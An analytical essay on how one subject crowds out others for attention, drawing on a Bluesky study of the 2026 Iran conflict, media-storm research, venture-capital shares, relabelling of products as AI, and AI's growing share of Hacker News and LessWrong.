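The Bluesky study by Kalashi and colleagues can show whose attention moved, which totals like these can't, because it followed the same accounts before, during and after the outbreak of the Iran–US–Israel conflict on 28 February 2026. It covers 645.5 million reposts of 91 million English-language posts over four periods of about three months each. Two periods came before the conflict, the third ran from its first day to late May, and the fourth ran to late August.

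Some of the new attention came from the many accounts that had reposted fewer than three times about the Iran, Gaza or Ukraine conflicts in the winter and became active in the spring. Some previously active accounts dropped out. The rest of the new attention came from people who changed subject. The group of users who gave at least 60 per cent of their conflict reposts to Iran grew more than tenfold, and nearly half of the users who had focused on Ukraine moved directly into it. Those who had focused on Israel and Palestine more often kept that interest or added Iran to it.

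For the 849,032 users active in all four windows, the average share of reposts moved as follows, in percentage points:

| Subject | Winter to spring 2026 (conflict begins) | Spring to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran–US–Israel | +2.18 | −1.73 |
| Israel–Palestine | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| Russia–Ukraine | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Other politics | −3.90 | −0.51 |
| Non-political | +1.50 | +2.43 |

Posts about other politics lost more share than posts about the new Iran conflict gained, so the war can't account for the whole drop. Non-political posts gained share on average, even though the study concluded that the conflict tended to displace them. Both can be true because users whose Iran share rose most tended to cut their non-political share, while something else was pushing it up across all users.

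Most of this was relative crowding out. People who reposted more about Iran generally reposted more about other subjects too, so those subjects often lost share without losing reposts. The association was strongest for Israel and Palestine, where each additional repost went with about 2.2 additional reposts about Iran, holding the other subjects constant. For other politics, the association was very slightly negative.

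When the conflict began, 86 per cent of users with an established interest in Ukraine changed their mix of subjects more than they had over the previous three months, compared with 43 per cent of all users. Those interested in Ukraine were also the most likely to shift back, with 73 per cent moving closer to their winter mix by the summer, compared with 37 per cent of all users.

About four-fifths of Iran's gain had disappeared by then, but it went to non-political posts, and the share for other politics fell further. A subject that loses attention to a crisis may not regain it when the crisis fades.

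Bluesky's users aren't typical of the public, and other events that spring may also have affected what they discussed. The study compares just one closely connected war with one more distant one, so it can only suggest that the connection protected attention to Israel and Palestine.

### Which subjects are most exposed

A subject seems most likely to lose attention when it shares the leading subject's audience but has no part in its story. Ukraine was in that position on Bluesky, as were foreign disasters during the Olympics, which competed with the Games for time in the same half-hour bulletin. Subjects that the leading story keeps mentioning, such as the economy during Covid, tend to gain attention.

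Subjects in the same story can still compete for attention. After the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014, the government and the ferry's owner were rival targets for blame, and attention to one displaced attention to the other both in the news and on Twitter. Two subjects help each other when people need both to understand what is happening, but compete when one can substitute for the other.

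How fresh an event is also affects its coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires draw far more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Eisensee and Strömberg found that for every person who dies in a volcanic disaster, 40,000 must die in a drought for the drought to have the same chance of appearing on American network news. A drought has no obvious first day, so editors can keep postponing the story.

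### What this implies for AI

This pattern is an imperfect guide to AI. The Olympics and the Iran conflict were sudden, and Covid at its height took up far more of the news than AI has. AI's rise has been slower than a media storm (a sudden, large and temporary surge in coverage of one story) and has lasted longer. The ratings below are judgments based on the pattern above, not measurements.

| Subject | Part of the AI story? | Fresh events of its own? | Same space as AI? | Likely effect |
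|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, electricity supply, copyright | Yes | Some | Yes | Gains |
| Jobs and the economy | Often | Constant | Partly | Holds or gains |
| Wars and elections | Rarely | Constant | Front page only | Little change |
| Climate change | Through data centres' use of power | Irregular | Partly | Some loss |
| Other new technologies | Rarely | Mostly product launches | Almost entirely | Largest loss |

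Other technologies look the most vulnerable because they depend on the same reporters, conference stages and curious readers as AI. A technology editor with room for one feature can choose between AI and virtual reality, but an editor covering an election doesn't face that choice. AI and virtual reality can also substitute for each other, as the targets for blame did in the *Sewol* case, because a reader who wants to know what the future will look like can get an answer from either.

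The closest thing to a direct test is Poleg's basket of Wikipedia articles about the future, in which subjects other than AI lost share between 2019 and 2025. The decline is consistent with crowding out, but it is weak evidence because those subjects may have lost share without losing any readers.

The evidence that AI has crowded out climate change is weaker. None of the climate studies above examines AI as the competing subject, and attention to climate change was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hulme (2022), in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked*, noted that Sky had downgraded its daily climate show after only 12 months, and wondered whether viewers had more pressing concerns, such as the cost of living or the war in Ukraine. Any comparison of climate coverage in 2021 and 2025 will also reflect those concerns and the natural fading of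 attention after the Glasgow climate summit.

A fair test would use the Swiss method to forecast climate coverage from the years before ChatGPT, then compare the forecast with what newspapers printed. It would work better with several outlets whose AI coverage grew at different rates. AI would be a plausible cause if climate coverage fell most where AI coverage grew fastest. If climate coverage fell at the same rate everywhere, the war, inflation or fatigue would be more likely explanations.

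## How coverage, promotion and relabelling feed a leading subject

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, but a launch four years ago can't by itself explain why AI gets so much attention now. Part of the explanation is that attention to a subject tends to produce more of it. When some outlets cover an event, their rivals follow. Editors then accept weaker stories on the same subject and assign more reporters to it, and those reporters need stories. Companies time announcements to catch the interest, and investors' money pays for more announcements. Meanwhile, firms and products that used to belong to other subjects start using the leading subject's name, which makes its lead look bigger than it is.

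### From one event to hundreds of stories

To show that coverage leads to more coverage, researchers need events that happen whether or not anyone reports them. Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995) chose events such as an earthquake in California and a major traffic accident, as described in Vasterman's *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (2018). After one such event drew heavy coverage, the press reported similar events much more often than before and ran more debate and comment about them.

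Crime reporting works in much the same way. Mark Fishman described in 1978 how a television reporter grouped three small stories under one theme, crimes against the elderly. Other reporters then looked for cases that fitted the theme and found them. In a wave of coverage like this, the number of stories can rise sharply while the number of crimes stays level or falls.

Newspapers can become much readier to cover an event once its subject has been in the news. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and five leading American newspapers ran 45 articles about it in the following week. In March 2019 another 737 Max crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and the same newspapers ran 351. The comparison comes from *Catching Fire in the News* (2026), a book by Boydstun, Laufer and colleagues, which UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* summarises. By the time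 of the second crash, reporters already knew the aircraft and its faulty flight-control system, so the story was easier to write. Some of the extra coverage was also reasonable, because the second crash was more newsworthy. Two crashes of one new model within five months suggest a defect in a way that a single crash doesn't, and this time Americans were among the dead.

Follow-ups also make up a large part of ordinary news. *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques* (Nicholls and Bright, 2018) grouped 61,864 British news articles by similarity of wording and found that more than half belonged to a chain of linked articles about the same event.

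#### Why rival outlets follow

Hardy (2016), in *Media Storms*, interviewed news editors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in 2013 and again after the Brussels bombings of March 2016. Copying was part of their daily routine. Newspaper editors start the morning by reading their competitors' papers, radio newsrooms pick stories from the newspapers, and television newsrooms take the most important ones from both.

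When outlets copy one another, coverage can exceed what editors think their readers want. When King Albert abdicated in 2013, an editor at *Het Nieuwsblad* suspected that four pages might have satisfied the paper's readers, but expected every other outlet to go big and decided to do the same. An editor at *Het Laatste Nieuws* admitted that a good part of its readership probably didn't care. Both papers were responding to what they expected other outlets to do, and those outlets presumably expected the same of them.

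Most of the editors said that imitation played no part in their coverage of the Brussels bombings, because nobody needed to check a rival's website to know that the story was enormous. Hardy concludes that editors copy one another most when they are unsure how big a story is. This matters for AI, since a news editor without technical training can see at once that a bombing is important but can't easily tell a breakthrough from a modest update with a good press release. If Hardy is right, AI is the kind of subject on which editors will lean heavily on one another's judgement. (Hardy didn't study AI, and the interviews covered one small country.)

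#### Reporters and companies

On the day of the bombings, Flemish newsrooms moved nearly everybody onto the story, including the staff of a women's website. A team that large covers things that would not have made the paper a week earlier. Those reporters returned to their usual subjects when the surge in coverage ended. An AI correspondent has no other subject to return to and must file stories even in a dull week, so a product update that nobody would have covered in 2019 can now get an article.

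Companies also help to keep the wave going. Annie Waldherr built a computer simulation, described by Vasterman, of journalists who respond to events and to each other. The simulated journalists produced news waves on their own, and the waves became more frequent, longer and more volatile when she added sources who promoted a subject. A simulation only shows that a mechanism could work, but the AI industry has plenty of such sources, and they time their announcements. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, when technology reporters were already paying attention.

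### How long a media storm lasts

Vasterman's 2005 study built on the work of Fishman and Kepplinger to describe what he called media hypes, each a "wall-to-wall news wave" that one event sets off and the media's own working habits then enlarge. His test was whether journalists were making news instead of reporting it, but this proved very hard to apply. It works for car accidents but not for suicides, because reports of one suicide may lead to another, which makes it impossible to separate the events from the coverage. Vasterman accepts this criticism and now treats media hype as a way of working that newsrooms can switch into, without asking whether the result is exaggerated.

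Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014) defined a media storm as coverage that passed set numerical thresholds. They drew on more than 50,000 newspaper articles that human coders had sorted into over 230 subjects. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) trained a model to judge whether two articles covered the same story, and used it instead of fixed subjects to group nearly two years of local and national US online news into clusters.

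| Study | Material | What counted as a storm | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasterman (2005) | Dutch coverage of "senseless violence" | A wave that the researcher picked out in advance | About three weeks |
| Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014) | Front pages of *The New York Times* and the Belgian *De Standaard* | Coverage up by at least 150 per cent, filling at least a fifth of the agenda, for at least a week | About 16 days in *The New York Times* |
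| Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) | American local and national news sites | An unusually large and widespread cluster of articles on one story | About 15 days |

Three quite different methods give similar estimates of how long a storm lasts, two or three weeks. This agreement makes the estimate more credible, although a rule that a storm must last at least a week excludes the shortest surges. Storms in the 2023 study averaged about 207 articles across 76 outlets, or fewer than three articles per outlet, so their size comes mostly from the number of outlets that join in. According to Nicholls and Bright, the storms in the 2014 study accounted for just over 11 per cent of all coverage.

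AI coverage looks like what Giasson and colleagues (2010) called a media tsunami, a succession of waves of increasing coverage on one underlying issue. They developed the idea from a long argument in Quebec about accommodating religious and cultural minorities. AI has been prominent for roughly a hundred times as long as a typical media storm lasts, too long to be a single storm. Its waves include the launch of ChatGPT and the sudden fame of DeepSeek in January 2025. Interest in each story fades, but the reporters, editors and publicists working on AI are still there when the next one arrives.

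Newsroom herding predates the internet. A Dutch group led by Wouter van Atteveldt looked for news waves in about four million articles that the newspaper *De Telegraaf* published between 1950 and 2014. They expected commercial pressure to have made waves more common, but found no increase. If herding is that old, it can explain how a subject leads the news for a few weeks, but it is a poor explanation of why AI in particular has led for years, and money is a better candidate.

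### Where the money went

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for a stake. Every firm that tracks AI's share of it reports a steep rise, but their figures differ widely. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI's share of worldwide funding at 7 per cent in 2023, 15 per cent in 2024 and more than a quarter in 2025. The research firm CB Insights put it at 51 per cent for most of 2025, according to Foley's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025).

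AI takes a larger share of venture capital in the United States. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* puts it at 65 per cent of the money invested in 2025 up to the time of writing. The American venture-capital association, NVCA, publishes its figures jointly with PitchBook, and its data to September 2026 put the share at 82.7 per cent (NVCA, 2026).

#### What other sectors lost

Companies outside AI went from 35 per cent of American venture money to 17.3 per cent in about a year. Unless the total roughly doubled over that time, they raised less money than before.

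Worldwide venture funding reached $698.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts the American part at $515.8 billion. AI companies took 82.7 per cent of that, which left about $89 billion for companies outside AI. If the American total also doubled, those companies received almost the same amount as in the same period of 2025.

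Worldwide, funding for other sectors may have risen a little. Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025) reported that AI took 46 per cent of the $97 billion invested in start-ups worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves about $52 billion for everything else. Chauhan's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) put healthcare and biotech funding at $15.8 billion that quarter. A year later AI's share was almost two-thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Subtracting the first-half total in Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) from the nine-month total gives about $188 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which other sectors received around $65 billion. The totals may come from different counts, so the actual gain could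 be smaller or larger.

In dollars, then, the crowding out has been relative, but Dominguez reports that the worldwide number of deals fell by 23 per cent over the first three quarters of 2026. AI accounted for 23 per cent of deals in the third quarter of 2025, by CB Insights' count. If there were 100 deals a year ago, 23 of them in AI, there would be only 77 in total now. The other sectors could have kept all 77 of theirs only if AI start-ups had stopped raising money, which they haven't. Even though these figures come from different counts, far fewer companies outside AI must be getting funded, with the same dollars going to a smaller group.

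Many young companies would have struggled to raise money in 2026 even without the AI boom. Since 2022, the pension funds and endowments that supply venture firms with money have put in $169 billion more than they got back, according to PitchBook, and have become slow to commit more. Most of what they do commit goes to large, established venture firms, which leaves smaller ones short of money.

Much of the AI money also comes from investors who might never have funded anything else. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* reports that non-traditional investors took part in deals worth 91.9 per cent of American venture funding in the first half of 2026, and the venture arms of large companies in deals worth 82.6 per cent. A cloud-computing company that buys into an AI laboratory probably wasn't considering a biotech start-up instead. Unlike a front page, the venture market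 has been able to grow to make room for AI.

A sector with strong events of its own can still grow quickly. British and European defence start-ups had raised $12.3 billion by late June 2026, almost double the previous year, as the war in Ukraine went on. This fits the pattern for news coverage, in which wars and elections lose little to AI. (Some of those defence companies are presumably building AI systems as well, which blurs the line.)

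#### How funding buys publicity

A reporter can write up a funding round in an hour because it has a date, a company, a famous investor and a large sum. The Reuters report on the third quarter of 2025 led with the $13 billion that Anthropic had raised. Larger rounds make better headlines, and rounds have become very large. In PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025), the ten biggest deals account for 41.2 per cent of all venture funding in the year so far. Ten companies were therefore especially newsworthy before they had sold anything new.

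The company then spends part of the money on promotion. It can hire publicists, sponsor conferences, give its product away and buy advertising, as OpenAI did with its first Super Bowl commercial in February 2025. The publicity makes it easier to raise the next round of funding, which can pay for more promotion.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent American daily newspapers, found that articles were more positive in tone when only developers or vendors talked about their own AI tools. That fits the spikes of optimism that Carma found around launches and big investments. Neither result shows how much extra coverage a given amount of spending produces. Coverage also attracts investment, because investors read the news and like to put money into things they have heard of.

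### Taking the leader's name

A company outside the favoured sector can try to join it to get much better terms from investors. In the early-stage deals tracked by the *Q1 2026 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), AI start-ups had far more power to dictate terms to investors than other start-ups did. At the late stage, PitchBook found that the median AI company's valuation was roughly three times that of its peers. To get those terms, a company may have to build something new, or it may only have to change how it describes what it already sells.

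#### What happened when firms added ".com"

The best evidence of what a name alone is worth comes from the internet boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that changed to a ".com" or other internet name in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 per cent more than movements in the wider market would explain.

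The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online, and it didn't fade in the months after the announcement. Investors seem to have paid for the label. If they had been learning that a company was moving into a profitable new line, companies with real internet businesses should have gained the most.

After the crash, companies gained from dropping the dot-com label, as they had from adding it during the boom. In a follow-up study, Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) found that companies that removed it from their names gained about 64 per cent over the 60 days around the announcement. Managers clearly paid attention to the timing.

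#### Blockchain and a maker of iced tea

In December 2017, when the price of Bitcoin was near a peak, a small drinks company called Long Island Iced Tea announced that it would become Long Blockchain. It had no significant blockchain business, but its shares nearly tripled in a day. Nasdaq delisted the company the following year, and in 2021 the American securities regulator cancelled its registration.

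Long Blockchain was an extreme example, but companies' shares often rose when they announced an interest in blockchain. Cahill, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *I am a blockchain too*, examined more than 700 such announcements by listed companies around the world and found an average abnormal gain of about 5 per cent on the day. Gains were larger when the price of Bitcoin had been rising. Recent Bitcoin prices have very little to do with whether a company can make good use of a blockchain, so investors were probably responding to excitement about the subject.

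Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019) found that share-price gains from mentioning blockchain could be short-lived. They examined each American company's first mention of blockchain in a regulatory filing, and separated companies with real experience of the technology from those with only vague plans. Shares in the second group jumped at first, then lost most of the gain within about 30 trading days. The gains in the dot-com study lasted. Investors may have learned something from 2000, but the difference could also just reflect Bitcoin's sharp fall in early 2018.

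#### Relabelling as AI

AI relabelling is harder to measure, because companies mostly change a product's description and keep their own name, which leaves no single announcement date to study. The nearest thing to a count comes from Gartner, which in June 2025 looked at companies claiming to sell AI agents, software that carries out a task of several steps by itself. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers sold genuine agents. Many of the others had rebranded older products such as chatbots and office automation tools, a practice Gartner called "agent washing". The figure is one firm's judgment, and Gartner sells advice to buyers confused by such claims. Even if the true number were ten times higher, much of the apparent growth in AI agents in 2025 would have been a change of wording.

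Occasionally a product labelled as AI does not use it. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million on the promise that AI completed its users' purchases. According to the indictment, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand.

Most relabelling does not require dishonesty. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40 per cent of them. Often an analyst or a website had applied the label, rather than the company itself. Nobody had much reason to correct the error, because start-ups with the AI label raised 15 to 50 per cent more money in a funding round.

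The venture-capital figures have the same weakness. Bain puts AI's share of the world's venture funding in 2025 at a little over a quarter, while CB Insights puts it at half. They are almost certainly looking at much the same investments, so about a quarter of the money went to companies that one list classifies as AI and the other doesn't. Cybersecurity shows how this happens. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that the number of cybersecurity seed deals (the first money a start-up raises) fell for a second consecutive quarter in the third quarter of 2026, while AI security companies made up more than a third of them. A start-up that protects a company's AI systems from attack is both a cybersecurity business and an AI business, so whether cybersecurity appears to be losing out to AI or adapting to it depends on how the analyst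 classifies such start-ups.

#### What relabelling does to the count

Suppose a trade website publishes 100 articles a month, of which 20 are about AI and 15 about software that detects bank fraud. A year later, banks are using the same software, but its makers now call it AI, and so do 10 of the 15 articles. A researcher who classifies each article by its main keyword will find that AI coverage has grown by half, from 20 articles to 30, and that fraud detection coverage has fallen by two-thirds, from 15 to 5, even though nobody has changed what they read or write about.

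Relabelling makes crowding out look worse than it is, because each renamed article adds to the leading subject's total and reduces its old subject's. People who care about bank fraud are still reading about it, but the search no longer counts them.

If a count lets an article belong to several subjects, fraud detection correctly keeps its 15 articles, but AI still wrongly gets its extra 10. Such a count is therefore more reliable for measuring the decline of other subjects than the rise of AI. FactSet's count of earnings calls works this way, since a call can mention both AI and tariffs.

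Researchers can get around relabelling by tracking products instead of keywords. For example, they could list the fraud-detection products on sale in 2021 and count the articles about them in every later year, whatever the products are called by then. This misses products that didn't exist in 2021, so it will understate the real growth of AI. A keyword count would overstate it, so using both would at least give a lower and an upper limit.

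### Perhaps AI deserves the coverage

The obvious objection is that editors give AI a lot of space because it is important. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it, more than a billion people use it, and it affects schools, offices, elections and wars. On this view, newsrooms find out what matters through the sequence of event, imitation and follow-up, and the mistake was in the 2018 coverage of the Boeing crash, not the 2019 coverage.

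*Disappointment or hype?* found that the three American dailies mostly took a cautious tone and wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. This suggests that they were not simply caught up in excitement about AI. But a cautious article about chatbots takes up as much of the page as an excited one, so cautious coverage can still crowd out other subjects.

Judging whether coverage is proportionate requires something to compare it with, and coverage itself affects most of the available measures. Funding is a poor measure because investors follow the news. The OECD's count of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it would rise if journalists became more interested in AI, even if AI did no more harm. Chatbot use is a better measure, but people also try things because they have read about them. Kepplinger's rule was to use facts that can be counted without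 relying on the media. For AI these might include the electricity that data centres consume, or the share of a profession's work that software now does, measured from employers' records.

Even a perfect measure of importance would not show how much coverage a given amount of importance should get. Comparing similar events avoids that difficulty. A researcher could pair AI developments of about the same technical significance, one from a quiet month and one from just after a surge in coverage such as DeepSeek's, and count the articles on each. If editors are responding to importance, the two should get roughly equal coverage. If the one that followed the surge gets several times more, as the second Boeing crash did, then the earlier coverage accounts for some of the difference. The researcher would need to choose pairs in which the earlier event didn't make the later one more significant,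 as the first Boeing crash did with the second.

The effect of the label itself is easier to test. A researcher could send editors two versions of the same press release about, say, fraud-detection software, one using "AI" and the other "statistical software", and compare how often each is covered. An equal response would suggest that editors look past the name. I can only guess at the result, but the ".com" study suggests the label may matter, since investors paid for a name even with their own money at stake.

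AI would probably be a major news subject even in a newsroom that judged each story on its merits. Imitation, standing AI desks and company publicity probably matter more for marginal stories, such as minor product updates or old software relabelled as AI. Those are also the stories that compete for space with virtual reality, biotechnology and the other subjects a technology editor covers.

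## How online communities come to be dominated by one subject

A technology editor who has run three AI features in a week can choose another subject for the fourth, but many online communities have no one in that role. Members submit links and vote on them, and software builds the front page from the votes. A subject that slightly more than half of the members prefer can then fill most of the page, even if hardly any of them wanted that.

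Hacker News, a technology and start-up forum run by the investment firm Y Combinator, is the best-documented case, partly because many of its readers are programmers who like compiling statistics.

### How votes become places

The front page of Hacker News has 30 places. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, downloaded the top 60 stories every minute for several days and found that a published formula explained most of their order:

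score = penalty × (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

The penalty is 1 for most stories and less than 1 for those the site is holding down. Age is raised to a larger power than votes, so every story eventually sinks. A story with 101 votes after four hours scores about 1.58. Six hours later it would need about 477 votes to keep that score, but most stories collect their votes in the first hour or two. Places therefore open up all day, and new stories compete for them.

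Suppose a community has 1,000 voting members, of whom 600 prefer stories about AI and 400 prefer other subjects. They can choose from 30 AI stories and 30 others, all equally good and equally old, and a tenth of the members interested in a story vote for it. Each AI story then gets 60 votes and each of the others gets 40. If the front page has 30 places and ranks stories by votes, AI stories fill all of them, although only 60 per cent of the voters prefer AI and only half of the submissions are about it.

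The effect is weaker when stories differ in quality, as real ones do. Suppose each group has ten strong stories, which a fifth of the interested members vote for, ten average ones, which a tenth vote for, and ten weak ones. The strong AI stories get 120 votes each, the strong others 80, the average AI stories 60 and the average others 40. AI then takes 20 places and other subjects take 10, but an average story about AI still gets onto the page when an equally good story about databases doesn't.

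On sites that rank stories by votes, members vote on each story separately, without voting on the overall mix of subjects. A member who wants a third of the front page to be about AI may still vote for every good AI story. If enough members do this, the front page ends up with more AI than any of them wanted.

A story near the top also gets more readers and therefore more votes, which keep it near the top. Quality News, a project that tracks the site, points out that the best submissions don't always benefit from this cycle, so the front page may not match what members would have voted for if they had seen everything. It proposes ranking stories by how much more likely people are to vote for them than for an average story, after adjusting for the time of day and the position on the page.

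Some parts of the system work against a dominant subject. Shirriff estimated that about 20 per cent of front-page stories, and 38 per cent of those on the second page, carried a penalty. To prevent flame wars, the system also abruptly lowered the rank of stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. One story fell from fifth place to 22nd on its fortieth comment. If the rule still works as it did in 2013, it could hold back AI stories that draw more comments than votes.

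### How far AI has displaced other subjects on Hacker News

Between 8 and 21 May 2022, Hacker News members submitted about 809 stories a day, and 3.5 per cent of the titles contained an AI term. In the same two weeks of 2026, they submitted about 940 a day, and 24.8 per cent of the titles did.

| Submissions a day | May 2022 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI term in the title | 28 | 233 | +205 |
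| No AI term | 781 | 707 | −74 |
| All | 809 | 940 | +131 |

AI gained 205 stories a day, while the site as a whole grew by 131 and other subjects lost 74, or about 9 per cent of their stories. So a little over a third of AI's gain was displacement, which makes this a mild case of absolute crowding out. The site grew by 16 per cent, but because other subjects' share fell from 96.5 to 75.2 per cent, it would have had to grow by 28 per cent, to about 1,040 stories a day, for them to lose no stories.

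These counts don't prove that AI caused the fall. They probably make the displacement look larger than it was, since some of the 74 missing stories may still be there, relabelled with "AI" in their titles.

A surge in home-made projects works against dominance by one subject. Hacker News members present things they have built in a category called Show HN. beekthos (2026), in *Show HN*, introduced a website that counts AI words in Hacker News titles, and reported that this category had grown from 805 posts a month to 4,199 since late 2022. About 24 per cent of the posts had an AI term in the title throughout that period, so the posts without one must also have grown about fivefold, from roughly 600 to 3,200 a month.

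AI coding tools are the most likely reason, since they let people build in a weekend what used to take months. If so, AI has added many posts that a keyword count classifies under other subjects. Without Show HN, posts on other subjects in the May figures are down by about a fifth, though this is a rough estimate because the two counts cover different periods. Links to articles, papers and other people's work have fallen considerably more than the headline figure shows.

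#### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for AI's share of Hacker News in 2026 range from 14 to 60 per cent, and all of them could be right.

| What the count covers | AI's share |
|---|---|
| All new titles in 2026 up to August, with "AI" as a separate word | 14.4% |
| The same titles, with a wider list of AI terms | 21.9% |
| All new titles, 8 to 21 May 2026 | 24.8% |
| Whole front page, one weekend in February 2026 | 23% (7 of 30) |
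| Daily top stories, February 2026, about AI or written by it | About 40% |
| Daily top stories, August 2026, about AI or written by it | About 60%, falling to 50% |

The first two rows come from beekthos, whose narrow count includes "AI-powered" but not "OpenAI". The wider count also includes "LLM" (large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), "GPT" and the names of models and companies. The May figure is higher still, probably because it was based on a different list of terms or a different fortnight.

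The weekend in February shows how much the wording matters. frontpage (2026), a site that mirrors Hacker News, kept a copy of the page from about 7 February. Seven of the 30 stories on that page were about AI, including Waymo's simulation model for self-driving cars, a visual guide to neural networks and a programmer's reasons for joining OpenAI. Only two of the seven had "AI" as a separate word in the title. An eighth story, a complaint that the advertisements on Apple News are scams, could also count, since scammers often make such advertisements with AI.

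In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf (2026) examined the top five stories on Hacker News for each day in February. AI accounted for four of the five on 4 and 12 February and arguably all five on the 5th. Only three days had no news about language models in the top five. lcamtuf also ran the stories through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, and checked the flagged ones by hand. The 40 per cent figure includes AI-written articles about other subjects, so it is a poor guide to how many stories were about AI.

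Even so, voting does seem to favour AI. beekthos suggested this as one reason why the front-page figures were higher than the count of all submissions. The best check would be to apply one definition of an AI story to both the submissions and the front page on the same days. The February copy, at 23 per cent, is not far above the share of submissions, but it comes from a weekend, when the site is quieter on AI. (The word "AI" appears in 13.6 per cent of titles on weekdays and 12.4 per cent at weekends.)

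Readers' own counts vary in the same way. In an August 2025 discussion that frontpage also preserves, one reader counted six AI stories among 30 at the weekend, and another found 13 in the previous week. A third reader put the usual share at between a quarter and a third. None of the three had a written definition of an AI story.

### When the rise began

Zach Perkel, who works for an AI company, counted the AI stories among the 24,910 that reached the Hacker News top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), he found 39 in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023. About ten stories a day reached the top ten over the whole period, so AI's share in those quarters was roughly 4, 9 and 19 per cent.

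Perkel's last figure is harder to believe. Gizmodo gives 337 AI stories for the third quarter of 2025, which was then only 46 days old. That would average more than seven of the ten places a day, while readers in the same weeks were counting between six and 13 AI stories among 30. The upward trend is not in doubt, but the 337 may include stories that other people wouldn't have called AI.

faun.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* summarises Perkel's conclusion as being that the rise began with OpenAI's GPT-4 model in early 2023 and not with ChatGPT. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so nearly all of that quarter was already over. In beekthos' count, the first month in which more than 5 per cent of titles contained "AI" was February 2023, before GPT-4 and three months after ChatGPT. GPT-4 may have kept the wave going, but it didn't start it.

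Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, brought an earlier and much smaller wave. "AI" first passed 1 per cent of titles in October 2016. Castillo (2026), in *LLM research on Hacker News is drying up*, used the AI model Claude to examine the research papers that members linked to on the preprint server arXiv. In 2019, 41 of the 100 papers with the most votes were about deep learning. From 2023 to 2026, 59 of the top 100 were about language models or AI more broadly.

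Readers of research papers were evidently very interested in AI well before everybody else, and their interest grew by less than half while AI's share of all titles multiplied. When Castillo wrote in April 2026, the share of Hacker News stories linking to arXiv had been falling for some months, even though AI as a whole was near its peak. Discussion of AI on the site has moved from research towards products and tools.

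Two of the highest-scoring papers in Castillo's later list were about LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor. They got 2,408 and 1,690 points, while the paper introducing the DeepSeek-R1 model got 1,351. A sufficiently exciting story on another subject can still outscore AI stories, as the strong stories did in the worked example, but ordinary ones have a harder time.

In September 2025 several members thought that AI stories were declining, but any decline was temporary. 3vidence, in *Ask HN*, had stopped visiting for a couple of months because most submissions were related to AI, and on returning found only one to three AI stories among 30. Another member, who had built a tool that labels stories by subject, had been finding four to eight AI stories on each front page and now saw one. Somebody else replied that the problem was as bad as ever or worse. In February 2026 "AI" appeared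 in 15.9 per cent of titles, the highest monthly share so far in beekthos' count.

AI's dominance did not depend on approval. In Perkel's data, the share of AI stories that were negative rose from 27 per cent at the start of 2025 to 36 and then 42 per cent, while the number of AI stories also rose.

### LessWrong, where nothing else shrank

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, helped to found LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning. Posts about Covid surged there in early 2020, but in 2021 none of the forum's six core subjects (rationality, AI, community, practical advice, understanding the world and improving the world) accounted for more than 30 per cent of posts.

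The number of AI posts on LessWrong rose sharply in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. That autumn, the site's team reported in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) that the number of posts on most other core subjects had stayed constant, but the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

Both facts can be true because the archive of all posts has no limit, while space on the front page is limited. The crowding out was only relative in the archive but absolute on the front page. Someone looking for a new post about reasoning could still find one, but someone who only glanced at the front page might have concluded that nobody was writing them any more.

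On Hacker News, by contrast, submissions on other subjects fell as well. This may be because submitting a link there takes seconds and members soon learn which links get votes, whereas a LessWrong post is usually an essay that somebody wanted to write anyway.

The LessWrong team had several explanations for the surge. Yudkowsky had published two very pessimistic essays about humanity's chances against advanced AI, and Google's PaLM language model and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared at about the same time. Programmes that recruited people into AI safety research were also beginning to produce researchers, who wrote posts. The essays and new models would have caused only a temporary increase, but the recruits worked on AI for a living, like a newspaper's AI correspondent, and would go on writing.

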